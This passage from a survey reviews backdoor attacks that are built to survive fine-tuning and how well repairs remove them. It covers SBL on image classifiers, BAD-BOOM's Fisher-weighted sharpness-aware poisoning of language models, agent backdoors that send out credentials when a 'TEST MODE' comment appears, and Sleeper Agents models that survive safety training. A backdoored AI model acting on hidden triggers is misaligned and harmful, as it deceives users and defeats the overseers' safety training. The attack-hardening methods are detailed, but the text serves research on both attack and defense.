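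Pham and colleagues gave the mixed stage 85% of the training images, the clean stage 10% and the user 5%. The conventional baseline trained on the first two portions combined, so both methods used the same images. The attacker poisoned a tenth of the training data with one of four triggers: the small corner patch of BadNets, a Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image, a pattern of wavy stripes, or a pattern that Nguyen and Tran's generator made differently for each image.

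The user tried plain fine-tuning at two learning rates, labeled gentle and strong in the tables below, with the strong rate twice the gentle one. The user also tried neural attention distillation and FT-SAM, Zhu and colleagues' repair, which perturbs large weights more during fine-tuning. The table shows ASR on CIFAR-10 after each repair for Pham and colleagues' EWC version.

| Trigger | Training | Gentle fine-tuning | Strong fine-tuning | Distillation | FT-SAM |
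|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture | Conventional | 58.30% | 8.48% | 22.29% | 33.13% |
| Blended picture | SBL | 100% | 100% | 99.98% | 100% |
| Stripes | Conventional | 0.57% | 0.38% | 0.57% | 0.51% |
| Stripes | SBL | 99.29% | 97.96% | 97.61% | 99.28% |
| Varying pattern | Conventional | 23.58% | 6.93% | 5.51% | 13.79% |
| Varying pattern | SBL | 99.94% | 99.94% | 99.94% | 99.85% |

The user could not have detected the backdoor from clean accuracy. After repair, it was between 91% and 92% for all of these SBL models, usually a little higher than for the repaired conventional models.

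The choice of constraint hardly mattered on this dataset. Across all reported versions, the lowest ASR after any repair was 95.98%, for the stripes with no constraint. On GTSRB the lowest was 98.53%. The conventional patch backdoor on GTSRB also survived gentle fine-tuning, with an ASR of 93.31%, so that test provides little evidence about SBL. Strong fine-tuning reduced the conventional backdoor's ASR to 3.09%.

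The result held on two other network designs. The weakest case was the stripe trigger on ResNet-20, a very small network, where the SBL backdoor had an ASR of 88.77% after strong fine-tuning, compared with 1.18% for the conventionally trained one. The result also held with only 1% of the training data poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the conventional patch backdoor then reached an ASR of 75.11% before repair, while the SBL version started at 100% and stayed above 99% after each repair. Extending fine-tuning to 200 passes over the clean data made no difference to the SBL patch backdoor.

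### Weaker survival on ImageNet-10

ImageNet-10 has ten ImageNet classes and about 10,000 training images, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. The user's 5% is therefore about 500 images, compared with 2,500 on CIFAR-10. Pham and colleagues tested three triggers on this dataset, leaving out the one that varies from image to image. The table shows results for the patch trigger, again with EWC.

| Repair | Conventional: clean accuracy | Conventional: ASR | SBL: clean accuracy | SBL: ASR |
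|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.65% | 99.36% | 89.15% | 100% |
| Gentle fine-tuning | 73.27% | 6.71% | 87.08% | 99.83% |
| Strong fine-tuning | 51.38% | 10.47% | 85.19% | 76.54% |
| Distillation | 41.03% | 5.23% | 73.69% | 74.03% |
| FT-SAM | 37.08% | 6.79% | 83.62% | 86.28% |

The backdoor mostly survived, though no longer completely. The blended trigger did worst against FT-SAM, where its ASR was 46.79% with EWC, 62.95% with gradient projection and 36.41% with no constraint. The constraints mattered more here than on CIFAR-10. After gentle fine-tuning, for instance, the stripe trigger had an ASR of 69.15% without a constraint and about 97% with any of the three.

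The contrast with conventional training is less impressive than it looks from the ASR columns. A repair that cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 37% has failed, and the user would probably throw the result away. The table does show that the same repairs did far less damage to the SBL model's ordinary performance.

Pham and colleagues attribute the better survival to flat minima. The partial losses also fit that explanation if these repairs moved the models farther than the repairs on CIFAR-10 did. The SBL model lost between 2 and 15 points of clean accuracy here and almost none on CIFAR-10, which suggests a larger disturbance. But lost accuracy is a poor measure of how far the weights moved, and they didn't report that distance.

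### SAM and the clean stage tested separately

The most informative experiment removes one component at a time, using the patch trigger on CIFAR-10. Every model had an ASR above 99% before repair, and the table shows ASR after repair.

| Training | Gentle fine-tuning | Strong fine-tuning | Distillation | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 14.08% | 1.79% | 1.21% | 2.50% |
| SAM only | 28.60% | 3.14% | 0.72% | 99.99% |
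| Clean stage with EWC only | 96.31% | 40.52% | 80.00% | 6.13% |
| SAM and clean stage with EWC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAM alone did little to protect the backdoor against three of the four repairs. This is some evidence against a simple version of the flatness hypothesis, in which a flatter loss should be enough for a backdoor to survive ordinary fine-tuning. Gan and colleagues' watermark, however, survived fine-tuning without a separate clean stage, perhaps because their perturbations targeted the backdoor loss, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

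However, SAM alone was enough for the backdoor to survive FT-SAM. Gentle fine-tuning left an ASR of 28.60%, while FT-SAM left 99.99% with the same learning rate, number of passes and amount of clean data. Adding SAM to the repair made it much less effective against a backdoor that the attacker had also trained with SAM.

Pham and colleagues explain the opposite case, in which FT-SAM removes a backdoor trained without SAM, by saying that FT-SAM shrinks neurons with large weights. A model trained with SAM may have fewer such neurons, which would remove FT-SAM's advantage over plain fine-tuning but wouldn't make it worse than plain fine-tuning. Perhaps the model is already near a minimum of FT-SAM's objective, so FT-SAM barely changes the weights, while plain fine-tuning can move them toward a sharper point. Measuring how far each repair moved the weights could test this.

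The SAM-only model's clean accuracy before repair, 90.20%, also looks strange. SAM reached 92.58% in the mixed stage of SBL with fewer images, and the mixed stage without SAM gave exactly 90.20%. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error, but this row is worth rerunning because much of the interpretation depends on it.

The clean stage shows nearly the opposite pattern. It protected the backdoor well against gentle fine-tuning and partly against strong fine-tuning and distillation, but FT-SAM removed it. This makes sense if the clean stage works by making the gradients small during the user's fine-tuning, because FT-SAM computes its gradient at a shifted point. In the earlier SAM example, the one-weight loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,w^2$ has an ordinary gradient of 0.04 near its minimum, at $w = 0.01$. With a radius of 0.1, SAM evaluates the gradient at 0.11, where it is 0.44, eleven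 times larger. If the curvature were 0.4 instead of 4, the SAM gradient would be only 0.044. A model can therefore fit the clean data very well and still move a lot under FT-SAM if its loss is sharp.

With both SAM and the clean stage, the backdoor survived every repair tested. Against strong fine-tuning, SAM alone raised ASR by about 1 point and the clean stage alone by about 39, but together they raised it by 98. ASR can't exceed 100% and can stay high while the backdoor loss rises, so these numbers don't measure how the two effects combine in the loss.

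A plausible reading is that the clean stage reduces how far fine-tuning moves the model, while SAM reduces the damage from a given movement. Pham and colleagues' second-order argument depends on the same two quantities, distance and curvature. With SAM alone, fine-tuning still moves the model far enough to leave a somewhat wider basin. With the clean stage alone, the model barely moves under ordinary fine-tuning, but the backdoor is fragile if a repair does move the model.

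#### How much the constraint adds

The "clean stage with EWC" row combines two changes, training on clean images and a penalty on forgetting. Pham and colleagues also ran each version of the clean stage without SAM, so the two changes can be separated.

| Constraint, without SAM | Gentle fine-tuning | Strong fine-tuning | Distillation | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.71% | 23.19% | 42.22% | 2.84% |
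| EWC | 96.31% | 40.52% | 80.00% | 6.13% |
| Logit anchoring | 99.58% | 85.73% | 58.39% | 9.34% |
| Gradient projection | 97.64% | 50.91% | 74.08% | 13.60% |

Training on clean images with no constraint raised ASR after gentle fine-tuning from 14.08% to 93.71%. With SAM in the mixed stage, the unconstrained version kept the patch backdoor at 100% ASR after all four repairs. So on CIFAR-10, SAM and the clean stage are essential, while the continual-learning constraint helps but isn't essential. The constraint matters more when SAM is missing or the dataset is harder.

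Anchoring surprisingly did best against strong fine-tuning, even though it uses only clean images. Much of the protection may come from keeping the model's ordinary behavior stable rather than from identifying the weights the backdoor needs. But the ranking of the constraints changed from one repair to another, and each entry is a single figure with no spread over repeated runs.

The clean stage adds training, uses smaller steps and leaves out triggered images all at once. Pham and colleagues' experiments don't include a control that adds a stage of small steps on the *mixed* data. If that stage protected the backdoor equally well, the rehearsal of clean fine-tuning would not be the reason the backdoor survives.

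### Gradient norms and interpolation

Pham and colleagues measured the size of each model's gradient during fine-tuning on clean data. Early in fine-tuning, it was much larger for conventional models than for SBL models on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and across several network designs. They argue that large gradients help fine-tuning push a conventional model away from the backdoored minimum.

This supports the idea that the clean stage leaves the repair with little to correct. The gradient comes from clean images, so it isn't evidence that the backdoor loss is flat. SBL seems to deliberately produce the small gradients that let Zhu and colleagues' blended backdoor survive fine-tuning.

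The interpolation curves for SBL also differ from those for conventional training, where the backdoor loss rises on the way to the fine-tuned model. With SBL, the backdoor loss stayed low and ASR stayed high along the straight line from the end of the mixed stage to the released model, and along the line from there to the fine-tuned model. Clean performance improved slightly along the second line.

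The curves show that fine-tuning left the SBL model in the same backdoor basin, with no ridge on the line between the two points. They are weaker evidence of the basin's width, because every plot runs from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ however far apart the two models are. If fine-tuning moved a conventional model by 10 units and an SBL model by 0.1, the SBL curve would look flat even if both basins had the same width. Adding the distance between the endpoints would make the plots much more useful.

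### When the clean stage erases the backdoor

The attacker's rehearsal can itself weaken the backdoor if the learning rate is too high. Pham and colleagues started from one model with an ASR of 100% after the mixed stage and varied the learning rate of the clean stage. At the highest rate, ten times their usual choice, the unconstrained clean stage reduced ASR to 7.07% before the model reached any user. EWC kept ASR at 82.09%, but clean accuracy dropped from 92.22% to 85.32%. At half that rate or less, both versions kept an ASR of 100%.

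This fits the weak result for SAM alone. Any flatness the mixed stage produced was not enough to keep the model in the backdoor basin once clean training took large steps. Yet after a clean stage with small steps, the user could fine-tune at the same high rate and ASR stayed at 100%, so the order of the steps mattered and the high rate alone was evidently not enough to remove the backdoor. The small steps probably let the model adjust to clean-only data without leaving the basin, and by then the gradient was small enough that a high learning rate moved the weights little.

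The user trained for less time than the attacker, with 50 passes over 2,500 images compared with 100 passes over 5,000. The 200-pass test suggests that more time alone would not remove the backdoor. A higher learning rate might, but Pham and colleagues did not test the user's training at any rate above the one used in strong fine-tuning. Raising the rate further would probably reduce clean accuracy, which some users would accept if they had reason to suspect a backdoor.

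### How far the results reach

Pham and colleagues acknowledge that SBL requires control of the whole training process, and suggest extending the method to attackers with less control. Anyone who trains and publishes a model controls the whole process, so the requirement is less restrictive than it may sound.

The experiments also let the attacker rehearse the user's fine-tuning unusually accurately, because the images in the clean stage come from the same dataset as the user's images and have the same ten or 43 labels. In practice, people often fine-tune a downloaded model for a new task. The gradients would then be larger, and a clean stage on the old task might protect the backdoor much less. Wei and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar images sometimes removed more of a backdoor is consistent with this. The networks were also small, and Pham and colleagues name language models and generative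 vision models as subjects for later work in their presentation slides.

The main gap is that Pham and colleagues assume SAM brings the largest Hessian eigenvalue close to zero but don't report measuring it. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a later attack on models that match images to text, reports a largest eigenvalue of 160,000 for the backdoor loss, compared with 327,000 for the earlier attack BadCLIP. Under the quadratic approximation, this reduction widens the safe radius by only about 40%. Measuring the largest eigenvalue for each row of the SAM and clean-stage comparison would show whether the flatter models were the more durable ones.

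### Independent tests and newer repairs

Peng and colleagues tested SBL against a wider set of repairs, including the path repair that Pham and colleagues had left out and several methods that don't rely on forgetting. The path repair barely weakened the SBL patch backdoor. The table shows ASR for patch triggers on CIFAR-10, with the share of poisoned training images in brackets.

| Repair | Conventional (5%) | SBL (5%) | SBL (1%) |
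|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.74% | 93.48% | 88.64% |
| FT-SAM | 3.50% | 60.03% | 59.58% |
| Pruning inactive neurons, then fine-tuning | 1.17% | 1.13% | 31.77% |
| Pruning neurons sensitive to weight changes | 0.02% | 51.63% | 81.48% |
| Reconstructing the trigger (Neural Cleanse) | 1.01% | 0.59% | 0.72% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 0.92% | 27.06% | 2.00% |
| Adversarial unlearning (SAU) | 1.74% | 0.60% | 1.01% |

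The results confirm that SBL makes a patch backdoor much harder for FT-SAM to remove, but the effect is smaller than in the original paper, where ASR stayed at or near 100%. Like Gan and colleagues' watermark, the SBL backdoor resisted the method that prunes sensitive neurons.

Pruning inactive neurons gave mixed results. In their own tests, Pham and colleagues removed filters from the last layers one at a time and found that SBL models generally resisted this better than conventional ones. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the models after pruning, and at 5% poisoning the combination removed the SBL backdoor as completely as the conventional one.

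Neural Cleanse and SAU (shared adversarial unlearning) removed the SBL patch backdoor at both poisoning rates. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that makes the network assign images to the attacker's class, then trains the network to ignore it. SAU alters clean images until the network misclassifies them, then trains it to label them correctly. Both methods therefore train on images similar to triggered ones. Fine-tuning an SBL model on clean images may produce almost no gradient, but correctly labeled images that activate the backdoor produce a large one.

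The advantage depends on finding such images. For the blended trigger on ImageNet100, with 0.5% of the training data poisoned, Neural Cleanse did not change clean accuracy or ASR, presumably because it found no trigger to remove. SAU reduced ASR from 97.56% to 14.87%, while FT-SAM reduced it only to 89.07%. The conventional version of this backdoor still had an ASR of 75.43% after FT-SAM, so the trigger accounts for much of the difficulty.

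That ImageNet100 model complicates the small-gradient explanation. SBL had reduced its clean accuracy to 72.52%, compared with 84.44% for the conventional model, and FT-SAM raised it to 83.84%. Most of the backdoor survived even though the model had a lot to learn from the clean images during fine-tuning.

The sharpness-aware poisoning attack SAPA, which has no clean stage, is a partial check on the SAM-only row. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, SAPA still had an ASR of 79.80% after FT-SAM, which is consistent with flatness protecting a backdoor against FT-SAM in particular. FT-SAM worked better on ImageNet100, where it reduced the ASR to 30.04% or 45.88%, depending on the poisoning rate.

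A newer repair uses continual learning for the defender. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, are a different group from the one that developed FT-SAM. They treat the clean task, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks in sequence. The repair should interfere with the backdoor as much as possible and with the clean task as little as possible, so they generate altered images that resemble triggered ones in the network's internal features but keep their original content. They then fine-tune with two terms based on EWC:

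$$(\theta_B-\theta)^\top F_{\text{clean}}\,(\theta_B-\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1+(\theta_B-\theta)^\top F_{\text{alt}}\,(\theta_B-\theta)} .$$

$F_{\text{clean}}$ and $F_{\text{alt}}$ are the Fisher information on clean and altered images, respectively. The first term protects the clean task by penalizing changes to the weights that clean images depend on. The second term equals 1 at the backdoored weights and falls to 0.2 when the weighted squared distance from them reaches 4, so moving the weights that the altered images depend on lowers the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term that rewards such movement, and SBL exploits this weakness.

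Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the version that doesn't need to know the attacker's label reduced average ASR from 99.64% to 1.41%, while clean accuracy fell by 4.31 points. Clean accuracy fell much more, from about 92% to 75%, when the attacker deliberately made triggered images resemble the target class in the network's internal features. The attacks did not include SBL. SAU's success against the SBL patch suggests that this kind of repair could work on SBL too, but a flat backdoor loss might force the weights to move farther, which could reduce clean accuracy more.

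## Broadening the backdoor basin in language models

Most people who download a language model train it further, without suspecting a backdoor. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues observe that this training alone removes many language-model backdoors. They attribute this to a narrow basin in the backdoor loss and designed an attack called BAD-BOOM to widen it. Like the mixed stage of SBL, BAD-BOOM builds on SAM, but it perturbs some weights much more than others.

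### Triggers, models and the user's training

The attacker adds poisoned examples to Alpaca-52K, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tunes an open model on the mixture. Zhao, Xie and colleagues used two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, and a Llama 3.2 model with one billion. Their triggers were "no cross, no crown", "DEPLOYMENT" and "Discussing Joe Biden". In one threat setting the trigger makes the model produce the insult "You are stupid", and in the other the refusal "I cannot help".

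The user then fine-tunes the model on one of three tasks that contain no triggers: judging whether film reviews are positive (SST-2), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or following general instructions (GPTeacher-Instruct). Combining every model, trigger, output and task would give 54 cases for each way of planting the backdoor. The baselines are ordinary SAM and AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models.

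These tasks probably disturb a backdoor to different degrees. General instructions resemble the attacker's clean data, so the model should already handle them fairly well and the gradients should be small, as they were for SBL. Mathematics problems require long worked solutions and may move the weights farther. The user also has no reason to train harshly, because they want a model that does the task well and aren't trying to repair it. This training is therefore an easier test for a backdoor than repair by a defender who suspects one and will give up some clean accuracy to remove it.

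### The basin along two directions

To map the basin, Zhao, Xie and colleagues start at the backdoored weights $\theta_B$ and compute the loss at points

$$\theta_B + \alpha\,\delta_1 + \beta\,\delta_2,$$

where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are perpendicular directions in weight space. A robust backdoor should show a broad area of low loss around $\alpha = \beta = 0$. Conventional poisoning often produced a small, steep pit instead.

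The backdoor objective in the slides covers the whole mixture of clean and poisoned examples, but the abstract describes a narrow basin of the backdoor loss. If the map shows loss on the mixture, damage to the model's ordinary abilities would raise it too. A map of attack success rate (ASR) is better evidence about the backdoor because ASR doesn't depend on clean examples.

The choice of directions affects how wide the basin looks even more. Zhao, Xie and colleagues argue elsewhere that a backdoor typically depends on a small, highly sensitive subspace of the weights. Suppose this subspace has 1,000 dimensions in a model with a billion weights. A random step of length 1 would have a component of only about $\sqrt{1000/10^9} = 0.001$ inside it, so the basin should look wide along almost any random direction. A narrow basin fits their argument only if at least one of the plotted directions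 has a large component in the sensitive subspace, as the direction of the user's fine-tuning might.

Results on a larger model also suggest that the basin is narrow in only some directions. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, planted a conventional backdoor in the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Rounding the weights to four-bit precision, which allows only sixteen levels, left ASR essentially unchanged (95.2% before, 97.1% after). Rounding probably moves the weights farther than a short fine-tuning run does, but it isn't aimed at the backdoor. Fine-tuning the same model on harmful requests paired with refusals reduced ASR to zero.

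### Why SAM may miss the backdoor

SAM limits the total length of the perturbation and treats every weight alike. Zhao, Xie and colleagues argue that in a model with a billion weights, this leaves too little perturbation along the few directions that matter to the backdoor.

The concern is plausible because the user's first training step can move the weights farther than the attacker's perturbation. In a model with a billion weights, a perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly, changes each weight by about 0.000003. The first step of Adam at a learning rate of 0.00001 changes each weight by roughly 0.00001, for a total length of about 0.32, which is three times the length of the perturbation.

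Whether SAM misses the backdoor depends on the weights' gradients as well as their number, because SAM perturbs each weight in proportion to its gradient. Suppose one weight controls the backdoor and has a gradient of 1, while a million others each have a gradient of 0.01. The combined gradient of the others has length $0.01 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$, so the backdoor weight moves by about a tenth of the perturbation's total length. If the others had gradients of 0.0001, their combined length would be 0.1, and nearly all of the perturbation would go to the backdoor weight.

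### An ellipsoid shaped by Fisher information

BAD-BOOM replaces SAM's ball with an ellipsoid that extends farther along the weights to which the backdoor is sensitive. An objective of this kind has the general form

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\sum_i (\epsilon_i/s_i)^2 \,\le\, \rho^2} L(\theta+\epsilon),$$

where $s_i$ is the budget for weight $i$ and grows with its Fisher information. If every $s_i$ is 1, this is ordinary SAM. With $g$ for the gradient, the first-order solution is

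$$\hat\epsilon_i = \rho\,\frac{s_i^2\, g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j s_j^2\, g_j^2}} .$$

FT-SAM has the same form, with the size of each weight as its budget, but its purpose is to remove backdoors.

An example with two weights shows what the ellipsoid changes. Let the backdoor depend on $a$ and ordinary language on $b$, and let the loss on the mixture be $2a^2 + 50b^2$. A ball of radius 0.1 around the minimum at zero lets either weight move by 0.1. Moving $a$ that far raises the loss by 0.02, but moving $b$ raises it by 0.5, so the worst point in the ball lies along $b$, and SAM would mainly protect ordinary language.

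If the ellipsoid extends 0.3 along $a$ and 0.03 along $b$, the loss rises by at most 0.18 along $a$ and 0.045 along $b$, so the worst point is now one that damages the backdoor. The one-step approximation also moves further along $a$. Starting from $a = b = 0.01$, SAM shifts $a$ by 0.004, while the ellipsoidal version shifts it by 0.11. A ball of radius 0.3 would extend as far along $a$ as the ellipsoid, but it would also allow $b$ to move by 0.3, which would raise the loss by 4.5. Training against such large disturbances to ordinary language could greatly reduce clean accuracy.

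This works only if the budgets reflect sensitivity to the *backdoor*. In the example, $b$ is the more sensitive weight for the mixture as a whole, so Fisher information computed mostly from ordinary text would give $b$ the larger budget and make the backdoor even less likely to receive the perturbation. Zhao, Xie and colleagues describe the favored weights as backdoor-sensitive, which suggests that triggered examples determine the budgets.

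As the model becomes more certain of the backdoor's output, the Fisher information on triggered inputs shrinks toward zero for every weight, as it did in the earlier yes-or-no model. If the budgets depended on absolute sensitivity, the perturbation would shrink as the backdoor became stronger. Each weight's budget therefore needs to depend on its sensitivity relative to the other weights.

The elastic weight consolidation in SBL uses Fisher information to keep sensitive weights from changing. BAD-BOOM instead perturbs them during the attack so that the backdoor works over a wider range of their values. Gan and colleagues' watermark training targets the backdoor more simply, by computing its perturbation from the backdoor loss alone.

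### How much the Fisher weighting adds

Zhao, Xie and colleagues report that BAD-BOOM consistently kept a high ASR after fine-tuning, with competitive performance on ordinary tasks, across the models, triggers, outputs and tasks they tested. Their abstract gives no figures for ASR or clean accuracy, before or after fine-tuning, and it provides more support for the claim that the attack works than for the explanation of why it works.

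The comparison with SAM tests the explanation most directly. If fine-tuning left SAM's backdoors at 90% ASR and BAD-BOOM's at 95%, flatness would help but its distribution over the weights would hardly matter. If SAM's backdoors fell to 20%, most of BAD-BOOM's resistance to fine-tuning would come from the Fisher weighting. Pham and colleagues' results on image classifiers give some reason to expect a large gap, since SAM without a clean stage did little to protect a patch backdoor from plain fine-tuning.

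Even a large gap could arise simply because BAD-BOOM perturbs the model more, since an ellipsoid with large budgets can allow longer perturbations than the ball it replaces. Running SAM at several radii would help test this. A more precise control would keep the same set of budgets but assign them to weights at random. If the backdoor still survived, the match between budgets and sensitivity would not be the reason.

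As with SBL, testing the geometric account also requires knowing how far each model moved during fine-tuning. The loss maps show how wide the basin is, but not whether the extra width mattered.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Zhao, Xie and colleagues used models that are small by current standards. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) followed conventional backdoors through longer training in models with up to 30 billion weights. These models act as software engineers, reading code and issuing commands. The trigger is a comment containing "TEST MODE" in the code or the task description, which makes the model send a file of credentials to the attacker.

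The user first trains the model for 3,000 steps on clean examples of successful work, then applies 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for solving software problems. The table shows ASR on 100 triggered inputs and the share of problems solved on a standard benchmark.

| Model size | ASR before | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning | Solved before | Solved after fine-tuning | Solved after reinforcement learning |
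|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

The backdoor fragility that motivated BAD-BOOM isn't confined to models with about a billion weights, but it is only partial. A backdoor that works once in fourteen attempts can still leak credentials if the attacker gets many chances. The attack success rate also fluctuated during fine-tuning instead of falling steadily.

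The results for the largest model are weak evidence about the effect of size. Planting the backdoor reduced the number of problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. An attacker who wanted people to use the model would be unlikely to release it in that condition, and a less damaged model might respond differently to fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning did almost nothing to the remaining backdoors. When the trigger appeared at the first possible position, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%. That is six more successes in 100 attempts and could easily be chance, and Zhan and colleagues consider it unresolved whether such increases are reproducible. These rates also can't show whether reinforcement learning moved the weights in directions that didn't affect the backdoors or barely moved them.

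Zhan and colleagues attribute a backdoor's survival to its initial strength and to how the clean gradient aligns with the backdoor's gradient, rather than to the width of a basin. Their conventional results fit either explanation, but they suggest that fine-tuning is harder for an attack like BAD-BOOM to survive than reinforcement learning, at least when the reinforcement learning is this short and the reward is unrelated to the trigger.

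### Training aimed at safety

Film reviews and mathematics have little to do with insults or refusals, but safety training can be much closer to the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' realignment trains the model to refuse harmful requests that differ from the triggered ones mainly in lacking the trigger.

The next table shows the results for two existing backdoors, the conventional one in Llama 3.1 and a Sleeper Agents backdoor in a publicly released Mistral model with seven billion weights. Earlier research found that Sleeper Agents backdoors survive safety training.

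| Repair | Conventional backdoor, ASR | Sleeper Agents model, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Realignment | 0.0% | 92.0% |
| Training against shifts in internal features (BEEAR) | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Training for consistency between layers (CROW) | 7.2% | 59.5% |
| Pruning less important weights (Wanda) | 74.0% | 0.0% |

Realignment had little effect on the Sleeper Agents model, but two other repairs removed its backdoor completely. Pruning showed nearly the opposite pattern to realignment, removing the Sleeper Agents backdoor but leaving most of the conventional one. A single width for each basin can't account for this. Either the direction of each repair must matter, or its distance must vary between the two models. The models also differ in architecture and in the tests Zhang and colleagues used to measure attack success rate.

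BEEAR is the more demanding test for a flattened backdoor. It searches for changes in the model's internal features that would produce unsafe behavior, as a trigger would, and trains the model to behave safely despite them. An insult or an unwanted refusal is harder for this search to find than compliance with a harmful request, because the defender must define unsafe behavior in advance. BAD-BOOM's two outputs could therefore survive this repair for a reason unrelated to flatness.

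### Repairs that move the model on purpose

A user who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train that one away, hoping to remove the original as well. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this on 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 agents. The triggers included place names, network addresses and the language of the request, and the attacker's actions included deleting files and transferring money.

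Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. Some originals kept working, fully or in part. In other cases, the original trigger began to set off the newly planted action, so a low ASR for the original action would not have meant that the trigger was harmless. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original backdoor never survived intact.

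The user then trained the model to behave normally when the planted trigger appeared. After this step, the original ASR was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The version that taught the model to carry on with its task reduced ordinary task success by about four percentage points. Backdoors were harder to displace when an attacker planted two to four together, and a new backdoor erased only 36% of them. Training the new one away still removed 19 of 21 original backdoors in the cases tested.

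Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this repair changes how the model reacts to triggers in general. Huang and colleagues did not measure loss basins, but the method probably moves weights that many backdoors share. BAD-BOOM may train the backdoor to survive changes to those same weights. If so, a flattened backdoor could resist the repair longer than the ones Huang and colleagues tested, although the repair could still succeed by moving those weights beyond the range covered by the attacker's training.

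Gradient ascent is more direct because it changes the weights to raise the loss on triggered examples. It therefore needs some of those examples or a good estimate of them. Gradients are small near the center of a flat basin, which would slow the ascent but not prevent it. However, leaving the basin doesn't guarantee a clean model. Zhao et al. (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, found that plain gradient ascent moved the trigger's effect to other classes instead of eliminating it. They report that adding a penalty to adjust the strength of the ascent and keep it from going too far removed the backdoors while preserving ordinary performance.

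Other defenders try to find the part of the network responsible for the backdoor before changing it. *Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models* (Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature and activation patching to choose where to make a low-rank repair, a weight change with relatively few degrees of freedom. Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts carry the triggered behavior. BAD-BOOM could weaken the curvature signal by smoothing the weights on which the backdoor depends. Activation patching might still find the backdoor, because a module can carry the triggered behavior even when small changes to its weights have little effect.

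## Where repaired models end up: backdoors that return after removal

When a repair brings ASR close to zero, the backdoor loss is high, so the model has left the backdoor basin. It may still be near the edge, though. ASR doesn't show how far the model has moved, because the trigger can fail as reliably on a model just outside the basin as on one far away. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested for this difference by checking how easily the backdoor comes back.

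### A few triggered images are enough

They briefly retrained repaired models on ordinary training images mixed with a few triggered ones that had the attacker's label, then measured the attack success rate (ASR) again. On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 1,000 images, one to ten of which carried the trigger, and retraining lasted five passes.

Any network will learn a backdoor from enough examples, so the result is hard to interpret without a comparison. Min and colleagues applied the same retraining to a clean network, one that had never had a backdoor. They used very few triggered images because even ten with a patch trigger would have raised the clean network's ASR considerably. A repair is superficial if the repaired model relearns the backdoor much faster than the clean network learns it.

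The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training data poisoned, averaged over three runs. All four backdoors had an ASR above 96% before repair. The image-specific trigger varies from picture to picture, and the clean-label attack leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct.

| Repair | Highest ASR after repair | Patch, after retraining | Blended noise | Image-specific | Clean-label |
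|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (never backdoored) | 0.90% | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| Pruning sensitive neurons | 4.24% | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% |
| Adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) | 5.77% | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.80% | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.81% | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% |
| Trigger reconstruction (BTI-DBF) | 2.64% | 100% | 99.80% | 68.57% | 99.97% |
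| Exact purification (EP) | 3.37% | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |

EP assumes that the user knows the real trigger, so it serves only as a reference. The other repairs all looked successful until the retraining. Feature shift tuning, a variant of fine-tuning, left the lowest ASR of all, yet every backdoor returned to an ASR of at least 85%. FT-SAM, which searches for flatness, didn't prevent the return either.

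The pattern held on two harder datasets. After retraining, the average ASR of models repaired with FT-SAM was about 91% on CIFAR-100 and 87% on Tiny ImageNet, against about 1% for clean networks. There were exceptions. On a larger network repaired with I-BAU, retraining brought the patch backdoor's ASR back to only 17.94%. With 1% of the data poisoned, the blended backdoor's ASR after pruning and retraining was 0.82%, below the clean network's 2.77%. Some repairs therefore do survive retraining, but ASR right after the repair doesn't distinguish them from those that don't.

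Someone who can retrain a model could also plant a new backdoor in it, so the test is mainly diagnostic. A variant that only queries the repaired model raised the attack success rate by 66 points on average.

### The straight line back

Min and colleagues interpolated linearly between the weights of each repaired model and those of its backdoored original, measuring ASR along the line to see where the repaired model had ended up. Unlike the curve in path repair, this line is used only to locate a model that has already been repaired.

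On the line between the backdoored model and the EP model, ASR stayed low until the backdoored model made up more than 80% of the blend. With the other repairs, ASR recovered by more than 20 points once the backdoored model made up over half, while EP's was still at most 2% at that point. ASR also stayed low all along the lines between the EP model and the other repaired models. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs reach the same region as EP but stop too close to its border.

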